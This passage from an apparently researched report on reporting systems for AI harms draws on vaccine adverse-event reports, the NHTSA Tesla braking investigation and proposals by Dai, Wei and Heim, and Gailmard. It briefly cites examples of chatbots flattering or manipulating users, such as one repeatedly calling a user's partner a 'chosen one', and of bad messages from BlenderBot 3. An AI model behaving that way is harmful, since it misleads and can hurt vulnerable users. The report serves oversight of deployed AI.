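Publicity, campaigns and duplicate reports can distort the ratio much more. The table shows invented variations in which the reports about the other versions stay the same.

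| What happened | Reports of invented cases on the new version | All reports on the new version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 30 | 200 | 5.0 |
| A news story about invented cases prompts 60 more reports of them | 90 | 260 | 11.5 |
| A news story about the chatbot's rude tone prompts 400 complaints about tone | 30 | 600 | 1.7 |
| Ten people each filed three reports, and the developer merges them | 10 | 180 | 1.9 |
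| One campaign sent 24 of the 30 reports, and the developer removes them | 6 | 176 | 1.1 |

Publicity can therefore hide a real problem as well as exaggerate one. Since May 2025, the public VAERS files have included follow-up reports about the same patient and dose, so anyone who counts every row will count some events more than once.

When the number of people exposed is known, a developer or regulator can use a stronger test, such as the group comparison that Dai and colleagues tried on mortgage refusals. They also tried it on past VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021, using national vaccination figures to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

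The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 between February 22 and April 20, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the size of the excess it looked for. Researchers did not confirm that young men were at the highest risk until later studies. The comparison benefits from hindsight, since Dai and colleagues knew to look for myocarditis.

### Drivers' complaints about Tesla braking

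From November 2021, more and more Tesla drivers complained to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, that their cars had braked for no reason. The cars were using driver-assistance features such as Autopilot, which control speed automatically. NHTSA had received 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by February 16, 2022, when it opened an investigation of about 695,000 cars.

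NHTSA (2026) reports that in a typical case the car lost 10–20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. The regulator found no crashes or injuries. Some of the data were consistent with a change Tesla made in mid-2021, when it switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone.

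The complaints alerted the regulator, but they reflected only a small part of the problem. NHTSA eventually counted 1,182 complaints of its own, while Tesla had 25,731. The regulator could get Tesla's figure because it has the power to request company records. Wei and Heim cite a European survey with a similar pattern, in which 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider and only 10% told a government agency.

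Tesla released software updates to reduce unexpected braking in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaints had also risen with a recall, the opening of the investigation and news stories, so some of the fall may be due to less publicity.

NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, more than four years after it began, without requiring Tesla to do anything. It cited the low danger to drivers and said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Tesla changed the software soon after complaints grew, but nothing establishes that the complaints or the investigation caused the change, so the case is ambiguous evidence that complaints produce fixes.

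Later investigations had varied results:

- Actually Smart Summon lets owners move a car remotely by phone. NHTSA investigated it from early 2025 after reports of several crashes, and closed the case in April 2026. It had found about 100 minor crashes and no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Tesla had released six updates in 2025 to improve matters such as obstacle detection (Particle.news' *NHTSA Closes Tesla Smart Summon Investigation After Software Updates*).
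- Crash reports that companies must file prompted NHTSA to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in poor visibility in October 2024. It closed this preliminary case in March 2026, but an engineering analysis of the software was still under way in April.
- A petition in 2023 asked NHTSA to recall every Tesla built since 2013 over unintended acceleration. The regulator refused in 2026 because data from the cars in question showed that they had responded correctly to their drivers (EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition* (2026)).

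In both the petition and the autism case, sincere people could have been mistaken about the cause, and finding out required independent evidence. A chatbot developer often has similar evidence in its conversation logs.

### Who would collect reports about AI

In 2025 Dai and colleagues proposed applying this approach to AI and called it aggregated individual reporting. It has three requirements: people affected by one particular AI system report their experiences, somebody combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and certain patterns lead to action. They know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets all three. AI incident databases mostly collect news events about many systems, and bug bounties usually deal with one report at a time.

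Their examples show how the collector, the calculation and the response could vary.

| System | Who collects the reports | Pattern that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (VAERS, in use) | CDC and FDA | A problem appears more often than its normal rate | Further studies and warnings |
| A bank's loan algorithm (hypothetical) | A non-profit | One group reports disproportionate harm | Gathering evidence for a discrimination case |
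| AI that writes up doctors' appointments (tested with clinicians' feedback) | The hospital that uses it | Similar errors that could harm patients, such as mistakes about drugs taken on a schedule | Feedback to the developer and advice to clinicians |
| ChatGPT (speculative) | OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour across many users | Restoring an earlier version and reviewing OpenAI's tests |

An organization collecting reports can set a statistical threshold in advance if it knows which harm it is looking for. Otherwise, it can group written reports by similarity and look for themes, though this gives weaker evidence.

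Dai and colleagues argue for combining reports by comparing VAERS with the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Researchers have found worrying trends in the combined data, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted. The wider problems may therefore have gone unaddressed, even though individual complainants got answers.

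The 2026 conference version, *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, makes the same proposal slightly more cautiously. Its abstract argues that individual reports "can identify" new problems, while the longer paper's abstract states that they do.

In a 2025 paper, Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries and found that one system rarely works for both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer information. They suggest a confidential system for learning and a separate one that lets a regulator investigate complaints. Wei and Heim also want AI companies to run their own reporting channels, as China already requires, because users tend to complain to whoever sold them the product.

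*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring developers to report a short list of severe events and letting everyone else report voluntarily. Reports would go to existing agencies with the relevant expertise, such as the FDA for medical device failures and ASRS for aviation failures. Developers who report promptly and honestly could receive legal protection unless they had been wilfully negligent. The list would start narrow, because vague rules produce many weak reports, and would grow as the agencies gained experience.

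Wei and Heim use data breach laws to show how much definitions matter. Some American states exempted companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### Objections to copying these systems

A vaccine stays the same for years, but a developer may change a chatbot every few weeks. A new version may replace the old one before there are enough reports to analyse. Dai and colleagues respond that reporting must run continuously, and that a developer collecting its own reports knows when it changed the product. An outside collector knows only if the developer tells it. The Tesla case suggests that a regulator can cope with changing software, but only if it can demand the company's records.

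Chatbot conversations are also private, so a collector can seldom combine several witnesses' accounts as NASA does. Dai and colleagues would let friends and family report too, and would accept descriptions of what happened over weeks as well as reports about single answers. For example, someone might report that a chatbot keeps calling their partner a "chosen one". This would help reveal harms that develop slowly, though a report without a transcript is hard to check. ASRS removes names and still publishes useful records, but chatbot transcripts may identify a person in many other ways.

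Under-reporting could be worse for AI than for vaccines. VAERS detected the rotavirus vaccine problem with about half of the cases reported, while users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 flagged only about 6% of its bad messages. Many of those messages were harmless, so people might report dangerous ones more often. Dai and colleagues also expect some groups to report more than others and some people to manipulate the system. They think only a working system can show how large these problems are. Gailmard and colleagues would rely less on volunteers by requiring developers to report severe events, but they accept that nobody can tell how common a harm is without usage figures.

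The hardest objection to answer is that no independent body both holds reports about AI and has the power to act on them. ASRS cannot act on reports itself, but it can alert the FAA, which has that power. Independent AI databases lack such a partner. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies, which compete fiercely and already withhold technical information, would cooperate as airlines did. Gailmard and colleagues want to use existing agencies partly because a new one would have little money. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

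Dai and colleagues reply that an outside collector can use publicity or the courts. They cite a study by the non-profit Mozilla, which collected examples of recommended YouTube videos that users regretted watching. It found that YouTube's algorithm was disproportionately responsible for such videos and that people who did not speak English were the worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm as a result.

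Dai and colleagues report more success with FairFare, which gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers and whose figures contributed to new legislation. But such projects often depend on grants, and UberCheats, a browser extension that also collected information from drivers, no longer exists. Dai and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem, but they advise anyone setting up a reporting system to decide at the start who will run it and what that organisation can do with the results.
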